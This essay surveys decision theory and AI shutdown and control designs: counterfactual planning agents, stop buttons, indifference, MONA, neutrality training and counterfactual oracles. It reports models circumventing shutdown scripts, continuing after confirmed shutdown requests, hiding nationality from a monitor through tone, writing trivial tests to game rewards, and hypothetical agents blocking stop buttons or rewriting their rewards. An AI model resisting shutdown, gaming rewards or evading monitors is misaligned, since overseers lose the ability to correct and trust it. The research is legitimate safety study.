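An agent choosing an action or a policy has to compare several options, but it will take only one of them. When it considers what would happen if it took a particular option, it is therefore usually supposing something false. An agent that can reason about its own program may be able to prove that the supposition is false, which leads to strange results.

The five-and-ten problem is the standard example. An agent can take a \$5 note or a \$10 note, and it receives whatever it takes. It knows its own source code. It spends a long but limited time looking for proofs of statements of the form

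$$(\text{five}\rightarrow U=x)\ \wedge\ (\text{ten}\rightarrow U=y),$$

where "five" means "the agent takes the five" and $U$ is the amount it gets. If it finds a proof in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. This looks foolproof, because the ten is plainly worth more.

The trouble comes from the arrow. In ordinary logic "if p then q" is a material conditional, which means no more than "either not p, or q", so it is true whenever p is false. Let $S$ be the statement that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 0. Suppose the agent could find a proof of $S$. Then:

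1. By its own program, the agent would take the five.
2. It would get \$5, so the first half of $S$ would be true.
3. It would not take the ten, so the second half would be true as well, because its antecedent is false.

So if $S$ is provable, $S$ is true, and the agent can prove this in its own logic. Löb's theorem states that any system that can prove "if $S$ is provable, then $S$" can also prove $S$. Given enough time to search, the agent therefore finds a proof of $S$ and takes the five. It has made no logical error. "If I take the ten, I get nothing" is true of this agent, but only because it doesn't take the ten.

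One repair is to have the agent first search for a proof that it will *not* take a given option, and take that option immediately if it finds one. The agent can easily prove that taking the ten yields \$10. A proof of $S$ would add that taking the ten yields \$0, and the two together would prove that the agent does not take the ten. If the first search runs somewhat longer than the search for $S$, it would find this combined proof and the agent would take the ten, so its logic would have proved something false. As long as the logic is sound, then, no proof of $S$ can exist within the time limit. The repair works for this agent, but it requires a rule that the agent do whatever it can prove it won't do, and it doesn't give "if I took the ten" a general meaning.

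Agents that use probabilities face a related problem. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) note that an evidential agent who is certain she will choose one option can't evaluate the other, because that would mean conditioning on an event of probability zero. They credit Wolfgang Spohn with the point that a sufficiently extreme prior can get such an agent to do anything, whatever she knows about the world. Giving every option at least a small probability avoids the undefined calculation, but the answers may still be misleading. Suppose she has to pick up either a \$1 bill or a \$100 bill. If she conditions on having picked up the \$1, she will infer that she probably had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who was buying \$1 bills for \$1,000. But if she had taken the \$1 today, she would just have ended up with \$99 less.

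Bonanno, by contrast, defends the material conditional as good enough for deliberation. His models use the beliefs a player holds before choosing, when she still considers every available action possible, so she doesn't know any antecedent to be false. That is a fair description of a person making up her mind. It doesn't fit the agent in the five-and-ten problem, which can work out what it will do by reasoning about its own code while it is still supposed to be deciding.

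### Subjunctive dependence

Functional decision theory (FDT) gives a different meaning to "if I chose otherwise". It starts from Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box holding \$1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put \$1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Because the predictor has already left, a causal agent reasons that her choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, so taking both is worth \$1,000 more either way. She takes both and nearly always finds the opaque box empty.

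Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the prediction does depend on the choice, though not causally. They compare this to two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither influences the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on the first can be fairly sure what the second shows. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares call their behaviour *subjunctively dependent* on that function. Causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe who copies down a calculator's answer would have written something else had the answer been different. Correlation alone is not enough, since if both calculators happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

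FDT differs only slightly from causal decision theory in its formal definition. Both use Pearl's intervention, which sets a variable and leaves its causes alone. A causal agent sets the variable for her physical act, while an FDT agent sets the one for the output of her decision function. The FDT agent then updates everything that logically depends on that output, according to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020). In Newcomb's problem this includes the prediction, because the predictor has an accurate model of the agent. With 99% accuracy, taking one box is worth $0.99\times 1{,}000{,}000=990{,}000$ dollars and taking both is worth $0.01\times 1{,}001{,}000+0.99\times 1{,}000=11{,}000$ dollars, so the FDT agent takes one box.

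An FDT agent doesn't treat every correlation this way. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people both enjoy smoking and develop cancer. An evidential agent avoids smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes because the lesion doesn't compute her decision function, and her choice doesn't affect whether she has it. She also pays in the counterfactual mugging. She uses an observation to determine which output of the function to set, but not to discard the branch where the coin fell heads.

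Defenders of causal decision theory, including James Joyce, have long replied that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people, and that a rational person who leaves with \$1,000 was unlucky in what she was offered. They argue that one can always invent a predictor who favours a silly theory, such as choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor pays for the predicted choice, however the agent arrives at it, so anyone can collect by predictably taking one box. They also object that a causal agent would, if she could, rewrite herself to stop using causal decision theory in future problems of this kind. Joyce and Simon Burgess accept this and maintain that rationality can be inconsistent over time.

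The disagreement is sharpest when both boxes are transparent. The agent can see the million, and under FDT she should still leave the \$1,000 behind. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people who would take both boxes in that position almost never find themselves in it. They compare the case to Parfit's hitchhiker, who is dying in the desert and will get a lift only if the driver can tell that he will pay \$1,000 on reaching the city. A causal theorist can grant that it is better to be the kind of person who would leave the money, and still deny that leaving it is rational for someone who is looking at it. The two sides disagree about whether to evaluate policies or acts, and more calculation won't settle that.

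It is also unclear when a predictor counts as "computing the same function" as the agent. Suppose one predictor simulates you and another reads a gene that happens to match people's choices just as often. An agent following FDT would take one box from the first and, it seems, both boxes from the second, even though the two predictors are equally accurate. FDT's defenders will say this is the lesion case again and the answer is right. Most real predictors would fall between these two, relying on rough impressions of how a person thinks. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that a less perfect model weakens the dependence.

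### Supposing the logically impossible

The decision function's output is a mathematical fact. If it returns "one box" on a given input, there is no possible world where it returns "both" on that input, just as there is none where 6288 + 1048 has a different sum. An FDT agent therefore has to suppose logically impossible things to weigh its options. Philosophers call these suppositions counterpossibles, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback relative to causal decision theory is the lack of a satisfactory account of them.

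The accounts of ordinary suppositions do not carry over here. No possible world makes the supposition true, so there is no nearest one to consider, and Stalnaker's absurd world gives no guidance. Conditioning works while the agent is still unsure of the answer, as mathematicians are about the twin prime conjecture, but nobody has a definition of conditional probability that covers logical statements known to be false. Even while the agent is unsure, conditioning would give the evidential reading, which has the same difficulty as in the \$1 bill case.

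The remaining option is intervention, which needs a diagram of what depends on what. Pearl showed how to infer causal diagrams from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no comparable method exists for logical dependence. Nobody can run an experiment in which 6288 + 1048 equals 7337 to see what else changes. Perhaps 1048 + 6288 should also equal 7337. If 6289 + 1048 changes as well, it is hard to see why the rest of arithmetic shouldn't change too, but if nothing else changes, the supposition breaks the rules of addition. Any answer has to stop the inferences somewhere, and logic doesn't determine where, because a contradiction implies everything.

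Yudkowsky and Soares show that asking what would happen if the agent used a different decision function doesn't remove the impossible supposition, even though using a different function is at least possible. The predictor modelled the agent's actual function, so to keep the prediction consistent with her choice, she must still imagine that predictors of that function predict as though it behaved like the other one.

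They regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. People reason sensibly about mathematical claims that may turn out to be contradictions, and an FDT agent needs only enough of that skill to work out how a prediction would change if her choice did. I am less confident. In their worked examples, they draw the diagram themselves, with an arrow from the decision function to the prediction and none to the lesion, and the recommended choices follow from those arrows. Until there is an independent way to decide where the arrows go, two people who both accept FDT can draw different diagrams of the same problem and choose differently.

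## Agents that plan in an altered world and act in the real one

Holtman's agents also choose actions based on the arrows in a diagram, but an engineer deliberately draws some of those arrows to differ from reality.

### From observations to an action

Holtman describes each agent with two diagrams. One shows the learning world, where the agent acts. The environment is in a state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent doesn't know in advance how the environment responds, so it keeps a record $o$ of every such change. The other diagram shows the planning world, which the agent's program builds afresh at each time step:

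1. A learning system $\mathcal{L}$ turns the record into a predictor $L=\mathcal{L}(o)$, which gives the probability of each possible next state after each action.
2. The program sets up a planning world that starts in the current state and changes as $L$ predicts. A reward function $R$ gives each step a score.
3. The program makes whatever alteration the engineer has specified.
4. The program computes the policy $\pi^{*}_{p}$ with the highest expected total score in this planning world. A discount factor $\gamma$ can give later steps less weight.
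5. The agent performs that policy's first action in the learning world and adds the result to its record. Then the cycle starts again.

Without the alteration, the agent is the *factual planning agent*. Its policy is $\pi(o,s)=\pi^{*}_{p}(s)$, so it takes the action that is best in a planning world that projects the real future as accurately as the learning system allows.

The *short-horizon agent* plans only $N$ steps ahead but keeps acting indefinitely. If $N$ is 10, it won't spend 15 steps building a better paperclip machine, because its planning world ends before the machine produces anything. Overseers have only short plans to interpret, and a mistake in $R$ about the distant future has no immediate effect on safety. Holtman says people could also exploit the agent's short planning horizon if they ever had to fight it.

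The *stop-button agent*, which Holtman calls the safety interlock agent, has an extra variable in its learning world. This is a mode $m$, which is either "go" or "stop":

$$\pi(o,s,m)=\begin{cases}\pi^{*}_{p}(s) & \text{if } m=\text{go}\\ \text{do nothing} & \text{if } m=\text{stop.}\end{cases}$$

The mode changes permanently to "stop" when someone presses the button or when the agent has run for a set time. Another interlock stops the agent if its projected score gets too high. The planning world has no mode variable. It is the same one that the factual agent uses, and it becomes counterfactual only because the real agent now has a working button.

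For example, an agent might make 10 paperclips per step, plan 10 steps ahead, and predict that someone will press its stop button after step 3. It could prevent this by spending the first step locking the door. With an accurate model, locking the door yields 90 paperclips and leaving it open yields 30, so a factual planner would lock it. In the altered planning world, production continues after the press, so leaving the door open yields 100 and locking it still yields 90. The agent therefore leaves the door open, and in the real world it makes 30 paperclips and stops.

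### The reward terminal

Holtman also designs an agent with an input terminal that lets people replace the reward function while the agent runs. In his example, the owners want to make people happy, so they first reward the agent for the number of smiling humans. When the agent finds that it can raise this number with drugs, they enter a new function that doesn't count people on smile-inducing drugs.

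The terminal creates a new danger for a factual planner. At each step $t$, the terminal transmits a reward function $I_t$, which the planning world uses to score that step. The current function counts new paperclips. The agent can either make paperclips or use its actuators to enter a function that always returns $10^{10000}$.

| Action | Score at the first step | Score at the second step, factual planning world | Score at the second step, altered planning world |
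|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 10 | At most 10 | At most 10 |
| Rewrite the reward function | 0 | $10^{10000}$ | The same as after making paperclips |

The factual agent rewrites the function. It would do so even if it expected people to resist and estimated its chance of winning at only 1%, because 1% of $10^{10000}$ is still $10^{9998}$.

To make the *counterfactual input-terminal agent*, Holtman reroutes the arrows so that every step in the planning world takes its reward function from $I_0$, the signal at the moment of planning. With this change, rewriting the function loses 10 paperclips at the first step and gains nothing at the second, so the agent makes paperclips. The terminal still works in the real world, so when the owners enter a new function, the agent reads it as $I_0$ the next time it builds a planning world and plans with that function.

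### Indifference

Holtman calls the agent "indifferent" to the future terminal signal. To define this, take a planning world $p$ and a variable $X$ in it, and make a copy $q$ in which some other rule $D$ determines $X$. The agent is indifferent to $X$ if

$$\mathcal{U}_p=\mathcal{U}_q\quad\text{for every } D,$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the expected score. In other words, nothing that could happen to $X$ would change the expected score.

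An engineer can often check this by looking at the diagram. If no route along the arrows runs from a decision through $X$ to a score, the agent is indifferent to $X$. After the rerouting, no such route passes through $I_1$, $I_2$ or any later signal. The engineer can also use this rule to design new agents, by cutting the routes through whatever the agent should leave alone. Deleting all the scores would make the agent indifferent to everything, including making paperclips, so the engineer has to leave enough of the other routes for the agent to be useful.

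Earlier designs by Stuart Armstrong and by Nate Soares and colleagues, both from 2015, made agents indifferent to shutdown by changing the score rather than the modelled world. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describe the method as adding a correcting term that always makes shutting down worth as much as staying on. If an agent expects to make 100 paperclips if it stays on and 30 if someone presses the shutdown button, the correction adds 70 to its score when they press it. Holtman built an agent of this kind in 2020, with a "balancing term", and he reports that it behaves exactly like the input-terminal agent. Counterfactual planning is easier to check, because anyone who can read the new diagram can see the safety properties that took dense proofs to establish for the earlier agent.

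*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), by Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, applies a similar idea to training. The designer marks part of the environment, such as a user's political opinions, as delicate and rewards the agent only for effects that don't pass through that part. To calculate the reward, the designer gives the delicate part the value it would have had if the agent had followed some harmless default. Holtman's terminal agent instead plans as if the signal will keep its present value.

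Indifference also falls short of what Soares and colleagues hoped for. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), they wanted agents that would repair broken safety measures and preserve people's ability to correct the agents as the system changed. An agent that is indifferent to its stop button has no reason to repair it if it breaks.

### Would a clever agent discover the button?

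The stop-button agent's design does not depend on hiding the fact that its real button works, which an intelligent agent could eventually learn. The agent can have a detailed model of the button and correctly predict that someone is about to press it. But it chooses its actions as if the button did nothing, so knowing about the button gives it no direct motive to guard it.

In an economic version of the objection, a rational agent would notice that the interlocks limit its long-term reward and would remove them. Holtman replies that this treats the planning-world agent and the learning-world agent as one, when only the planning-world agent maximizes $R$. One can describe the learning-world agent as maximizing something too, such as a function that equals 1 whenever the agent does what its program specifies and 0 otherwise, but by that standard any behaviour is rational. This is a good answer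 for an agent that chooses actions only by running Holtman's procedure, but it offers no assurance about a system that has learned some other way of choosing.

The reply is weaker if the learning system makes mistakes. Once someone presses the button, the real agent does nothing, so its record will contain many button presses followed by an idle factory and almost none followed by normal work. That record fits a predictor in which the factory is idle because the agent does nothing, but it also fits one in which the button itself shuts the factory down. With the second predictor, pressing the button would stop production in the planning world too, so the agent would have a reason to keep people from pressing it. Holtman discusses a related error, in which a predictor fits the record perfectly while ignoring the agent's actions, and he expects random exploration and a preference for simple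 predictors to prevent it in most cases. Exploration can't help here, because the agent does nothing after the button is pressed. Practice runs might help if they take place in a simulator where the agent keeps working after a press.

### The incentives that remain

Holtman claims to have removed only the *direct* incentive to control the button, even when the agent has a good predictor. Other goals can still create *indirect* incentives. For example, the agent might consider threatening to kill people unless they help it make paperclips. The button does nothing in the planning world, but the agent models the people there as believing that it works, so they are more likely to give in if the agent has already blocked their access to it. The agent has no reason to try this if it predicts that its overseers will always reach the button first. But if it predicts a good chance of getting there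 before them, blocking the button may be the first step of its best plan, and it will then take that step in the real world.

The agent is indifferent to the input terminal's signal, but it could still benefit from using the terminal's metal and electronics as spare parts or turning them into paperclips. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a steady supply of scrap and parts nearby. People have to make these arrangements in the real world, because the learning system builds the planning world from what it observes.

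The agent gets its paperclip count from a sensor, so it might also tamper with the sensor or with its own processor. Holtman would cap the count at, say, 5,000 per step, which limits the total gain from tampering to some amount $B$. He would also surround the equipment with alarms and subtract $200B$ from the score for any break-in they detect. Even if tampering had a 99% chance of going undetected, its expected penalty would be $2B$, more than the agent could gain.

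Alarms can miss things, so Holtman adds a decoy button in a less heavily protected zone. Pressing it earns the agent more than $B$. If the agent finds an easy way to fool the alarms, its best plan is to press the decoy first, which stops the real agent. The planning world leaves out this interlock, so the agent has no reason to disable it beforehand.

Even with these measures, errors in the predictor remain a danger, and a random exploratory action might damage an interlock. Holtman doesn't think anyone can reduce such risks to zero, and he recommends several independent safeguards. The agent might also build a second agent to help it. It would have no reason to give this sub-agent a stop button, because a stop button adds nothing to the score in the planning world. Stopping the main agent would then leave the sub-agent running, and Holtman calls the general problem of stopping sub-agents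 unsolved.

The learning system's models of real people can also cause problems, because in the planning world they react to the altered conditions. In simulations that Holtman published in 2020, the modeled people physically attack the agent because their input terminal doesn't work. The real terminal does work, so the real agent could prepare for an attack that nobody has any reason to make.

### Editing objects in the planning world

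If the planning world contains a readable list of physical objects, an engineer can edit the list before the agent plans. She could add a strong barrier around the agent's processor without paying to build a real one. She could also give the modelled people powerful weapons or allies, so that the agent expects to lose a fight and doesn't start one. Holtman warns that this second edit could make the input-terminal agent more dangerous, because the modelled people may already be attacking it.

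Editing can also remove things from the planning world. If the planning world leaves out a weapon that people have, the agent won't plan around it, and people are more likely to win a real fight against the agent. Holtman points out that an emergency stop button on the input terminal already works like such a weapon.

Both kinds of editing require a world model that people can read, and Holtman acknowledges that a learning system may produce one that is almost a black box. Cutting an arrow between the agent's own components is easier, because the programmer writes that part of the model by hand. But developers now build most general-purpose agents from language models, which have no such hand-written part. More recent proposals therefore change what training rewards.

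### Rewarding one step at a time

An agent is "reward hacking" when it earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training strengthens an action if it leads to high rewards later, so an early step that sets up a hack gets credit for the hack. A team at Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed cutting this connection. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and it trains the agent to choose

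$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a}\left[\,r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)\,\right],$$

where $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later. Training treats each action as though nothing after it will count, much as Holtman's short-horizon agent would with a horizon of one step. The foresight has to come from the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove, from the same sort of diagrams, that the agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval and none to influence later states or rewards.

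Researchers tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model, with two-step tasks. In one task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by poor code that passed them. Under MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate tests it hadn't written.

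In another task, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model stopped triggering the monitor but still scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to pass the information on through tone, writing more sceptically about an English teacher than about a Welsh teacher with identical finances. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the model's performance dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the same change had little effect on its performance.

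Another experiment tested a longer task in a simple grid world, without a language model. The agent had to push one box into a hole, and the episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. Agents trained with a long horizon blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes in for double the reward, but the one-step agent didn't.

The approval must not depend on actual outcomes. When the researchers based it on what a frozen copy of the model later decided in the loan task, the model encoded nationality in its summaries again, because it learned to write summaries that influenced the copy. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as code that recognizes the expected tests and prints the stored answers. Its agent still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval. Farquhar and colleagues expect it to miss good strategies that overseers don't understand,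 such as a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first thought was a blunder, and they didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025. The experiments show that the method can work when the researchers knew what the hack would be and could divide the task into suitable steps. It is much less clear how long a step should be for a system that can do serious harm in one action.

### Ignoring the chance of shutdown

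Cullen and colleagues name three experimentally supported proposals for keeping agents from resisting shutdown. One, from Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, uses learning algorithms such as Q-learning. Q-learning estimates an action's value as if the best available action will follow it, so interruptions don't lower the estimate. Another proposal changes the training problem so that agents accept shutdown requests when they come, but otherwise act as if they could refuse them without penalty. These agents resemble Holtman's stop-button agent. Holtman's 2021 paper contains no experiments, but his 2020 simulations used an agent that behaves like the one with the input terminal.

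The remaining proposal is by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley suggests training agents to have preferences only between "trajectories" of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. Such an agent prefers making 100 paperclips in ten steps to making 50 in ten steps, but it has no preference between a ten-step run and a three-step run. Here "no preference" means that it chooses between them at random. He proves that, together with some other conditions, this leads to a rule he calls Neutrality+. If options $X$ and $Y$ could both lead to the same set of lengths, the agent chooses $X$ when

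$$\sum_{l}u(X\mid l)>\sum_{l}u(Y\mid l),$$

where $u(X\mid l)$ is the expected score of $X$ if the run has length $l$. The probabilities of the different lengths do not appear.

In the locked-door example, leaving the door open yields 30 paperclips if shutdown comes early and 100 if it doesn't, and each is equally likely. Locking it takes one step of work, which reduces the yields to 20 and 90, but it lowers the chance of an early shutdown to 10%. An ordinary agent compares the expected yields, 65 for leaving the door open and 83 for locking it, and locks it. A Neutrality+ agent adds the two yields without weighting them by their probabilities, gets 130 for open and 110 for locked, and leaves the door open. It plans as though it could not affect when shutdown happens, but because of its preferences rather than an altered belief like the one Holtman builds into a planning world.

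The training method makes repetition less rewarding. The agent goes through the same small task many times without remembering its earlier choices. In the $i$-th attempt, a coin of value $c$ earns

$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\times\frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $a$ is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, $k$ is the number of available lengths, $m$ is the most it could collect in a run of this length, and $\lambda$ is a constant below 1, which Cullen and colleagues set at 0.9 for their grid agents. Dividing by $m$ removes the advantage of a longer run. If the agent chose the long run in both of its first two attempts, choosing it again multiplies the reward by 0.9, while switching to the short run multiplies it by about 1.11. An agent that can't remember its choices does best by picking a length at random and then collecting as much as it can.

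Thornley, Roman and colleagues first showed in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024) that simple agents could learn this on small grids. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural-network agents on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others, each with a button that delayed shutdown. They measured neutrality by how evenly an agent chose between the two run lengths, with 1 for an even split and 0 for always choosing the same one. Agents trained with two different algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77. An agent that scored 0.75 on a single grid would choose one length about 79% of the time. The agents collected about three quarters of the coins available for the length they chose, and did 11% or 18% better on this measure than agents with an ordinary reward, depending on the algorithm. A language model choosing between written options in similar tasks scored 0.96 for neutrality and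 always picked the best option for its chosen length.

A fuller account of the project, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, describes a test closer to the behaviour that worries people. Two language models could give something up to influence when shutdown happened, which they had not practised in training. The new reward lowered the average probability that they would do so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which this was the most likely choice fell from more than half to 1% or less. This is evidence that the training carries over to new situations, but probabilities of 0.30 and 0.23 are still high for a model that would get many opportunities.

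### Whether the alteration is worth its cost

Thorstad argues that neutral agents give up too much. In his example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, and the longer run lets it collect two coins instead of one. An ordinary agent presses the button, while a neutral one presses it only half the time. The loss can grow without limit as more coins are put within reach of the longer run, but with two possible lengths, a neutral agent that otherwise plays perfectly still collects at least half the maximum on average. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he will be better off if he hasn't paid his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail. Both ignore how their choice affects which outcome they get.

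Cullen and colleagues accept that expected coins would be a more intuitive measure of usefulness, but an agent that did well on it would have to prefer longer runs, and they think such agents are liable to resist shutdown. The feature Thorstad counts as a drawback is therefore also the one that makes the design work. Holtman's stop-button agent may have less of this drawback, because its planning world omits only the official stop mechanism. If it predicts that a flat battery will end production, it still has a reason to recharge.

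Whether the drawbacks are worth accepting depends on how strongly agents would otherwise resist being stopped. Thornley proves that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if nobody presses the button will reliably prevent the press. Thorstad objects that this ignores what happens when people ask the agent to stop. He argues that a request is evidence that carrying on would have bad results, and that an agent that cares about human preferences would also have a reason to comply simply because people want it to. He thinks the agent's goals need only be good enough that it wouldn't cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Holtman's designs are for the case where even that assumption is wrong, and they don't require the agent to understand why anyone pressed the button.

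Experiments on existing models give some support to both sides. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 language models worked on maths problems and learned partway that continuing would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the script between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply, which suggests that unclear instructions caused much of it.

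Unclear instructions are a less convincing explanation for a result in *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers inserted shutdown requests at ten points in software tasks and recorded coding sessions, and gave seven models a tool for checking whether each request was authorized. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine but carried on, saying that they had unfinished work. A model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its behaviour, but unfinished work is also a factual planner's reason to lock the door.

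## Answers computed as if nobody will read them

A system that only answers questions can't act on the world directly, but people read its answers and act on them, so an answer can change the situation it describes. A system rewarded for accuracy can then do well by giving an answer that leads people to make it true.

### Forecasts that come true because someone published them

Suppose a system publishes a weekly forecast of the chance that a bank will suffer a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. In a week without a forecast, the chance of a run is 4%. A published forecast below 10% reassures depositors and lowers the chance to 2%. A forecast of 10% or more alarms them and raises it to 99%.

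Two different forecasts are therefore correct once published. Announcing 2% makes the chance of a run 2%, and announcing 99% makes it 99%. Each is a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still right after people have reacted to it. Suppose we score forecasts by their squared difference from the outcome, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. A correct forecast of $p$ then has an average error of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0196 for the 2% forecast and 0.0099 for the 99% one. The system therefore gets its best score by announcing 99%, which makes a run almost certain.

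Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) give a similar example in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, where a model predicts that a share price will fall and the prediction triggers the sale that lowers it. They argue that a system maximizing accuracy has an incentive to push the world towards whatever is easiest to predict, and note that live humans are harder to predict than dead ones. People may not be able to protect themselves by ignoring a bad forecast. If a bank run is forecast, all depositors would be better off if nobody panicked, but those who expect others to panic do better by withdrawing their money first.

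Other questions have no fixed point. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 60%, but the government guarantees all deposits if the forecast is 10% or higher, which cuts the chance to 2%. Every forecast below 10% is then far too low, and every other forecast is too high. This is a good result for a warning because, as Holtman points out, people who ask about future risks want predictions that lead to the harm being prevented.

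### Scoring only the unread answers

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that can only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) pessimistically assumed that an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would lead its users to release it. They wanted a design that would still give useful answers but have no reason to give any answer that would lead to its release.

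Their counterfactual oracle writes an answer, and there is a small probability that a random event hides it before anyone sees it. If the answer is hidden, an automatic system later scores its accuracy against what happened in the world. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read the answer.

Write $E$ for an erasure, $o$ for the oracle's answer, and $F$ for the quantity in question, which is 1 if the bank has a run and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

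$$R=I_E\,S(F,o),\qquad S(F,o)=-(F-o)^2,$$

where $I_E$ is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. Only erased answers contribute to the expected reward, so

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid o]=-P(E)\left[\operatorname{Var}(F\mid E)+\big(\mathbb{E}[F\mid E]-o\big)^2\right].$$

The variance term measures how unpredictable runs are in weeks when nobody reads a forecast. The oracle can't change it, because nobody sees $o$ in those weeks. The squared term is zero when $o=\mathbb{E}[F\mid E]$, so the best answer is the best forecast for the case where nobody reads it. The probability of an erasure multiplies both terms, so it doesn't affect the best answer as long as it is above zero.

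The oracle's best answer for the bank is 4%. If it answered 99%, its average squared error after an erasure would be about 0.94 instead of 0.04. The oracle would get no reward for causing runs in other weeks or for persuading its readers to release it. The argument works only if the oracle can't influence the random event or fool the automatic scorer.

The answer is slightly wrong once published, since a forecast of 4% lowers the chance to 2%. Armstrong and O'Rourke show a larger gap in an experiment where they trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned between 0 and 25 if nobody saw its forecast. If people did see it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones. For a company that would have earned 6 without a forecast, the network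 predicts 6, and the company earns 7.8 once that forecast is published. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true on publication. Users of a counterfactual oracle therefore have to work out for themselves how much reading the answer will change the outcome.

The users also have to accept that some answers will be erased. If one answer in a hundred is erased, the oracle learns nothing from the other 99. After an erasure, the users must not ask a second oracle the same question. If they did, the first oracle would be forecasting a week in which depositors read the second oracle's forecast, and that forecast could start a bank run.

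Holtman's version always shows its answer to real people. The oracle is an agent whose only action is to display text on a screen. In its planning world, the screen stays blank whatever answer the oracle picks. The oracle searches for the answer that best describes what happens in that world, then displays it on the real screen. An answer's effect on readers can't raise its score, so such effects don't influence which answer the oracle chooses.

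The learning system now has the difficult task of predicting how people behave in front of a blank screen, which it has never observed. Holtman interprets the random erasures in the earlier design as exploration that supplies these observations. He also suggests learning from times when people asked about something else. If the oracle only answered a question about wheat prices one week, the bank's depositors learned nothing about the bank from it, so they should behave much as they would if the screen had been blank. This would work less well if depositors expected a forecast about the bank, because they might take its absence as bad news.

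### Why plans are harder than forecasts

Erasure works for the bank because the forecast can be checked against what happens that week, even if nobody reads it. This doesn't work for a plan, because if nobody reads it, nobody tries it, and there is no result to score.

Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking an oracle whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. The questioner chose the treatment, so the test can go ahead whatever the oracle said. Similarly, a dispatcher could ask how likely the medicine is to arrive by ferry, provided she sends it by ferry after an erasure. But if the oracle writes the plan itself, testing the plan means carrying out the oracle's output. The oracle's score would then depend on what its output does to the world, which erasure was supposed to prevent.

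Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people use the oracle's answers but limits what it can answer. This "low-bandwidth" oracle picks from a short list of answers that people consider safe. For example, people deciding which research project to fund could fund both the oracle's choice and a random project, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. But the oracle couldn't suggest a project that wasn't on the list.

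One workaround is to ask the system to forecast the plan people would have written if it had stayed silent. Suppose a city wants a flood defence plan. After an erasure, its engineers spend a month writing one, and the automatic scorer compares their document with the oracle's prediction of it. When there is no erasure, the engineers read the prediction immediately instead of spending the month. The oracle's best strategy is to predict the engineers' work, so it has no reason to add anything of its own.

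The plan will only be about as good as what those engineers would write in a month. The city could instead ask what a thousand engineers would write in twenty years, but nobody will assemble that team after an erasure, so nobody can score the answer. The prediction would have to come from a model that had learned enough about the world from other data to forecast cases that are never scored.

### Reading the work of imaginary authors

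Hubinger and colleagues propose using language models this way. They treat a language model as a model of the world that predicts what text someone collecting data from the internet would find. Prompting the model means supposing that a certain text exists, and the model predicts what comes next. Someone could describe a world in which a research group has had years to work on a problem, then have the model write the group's final report. The paper's main example is research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

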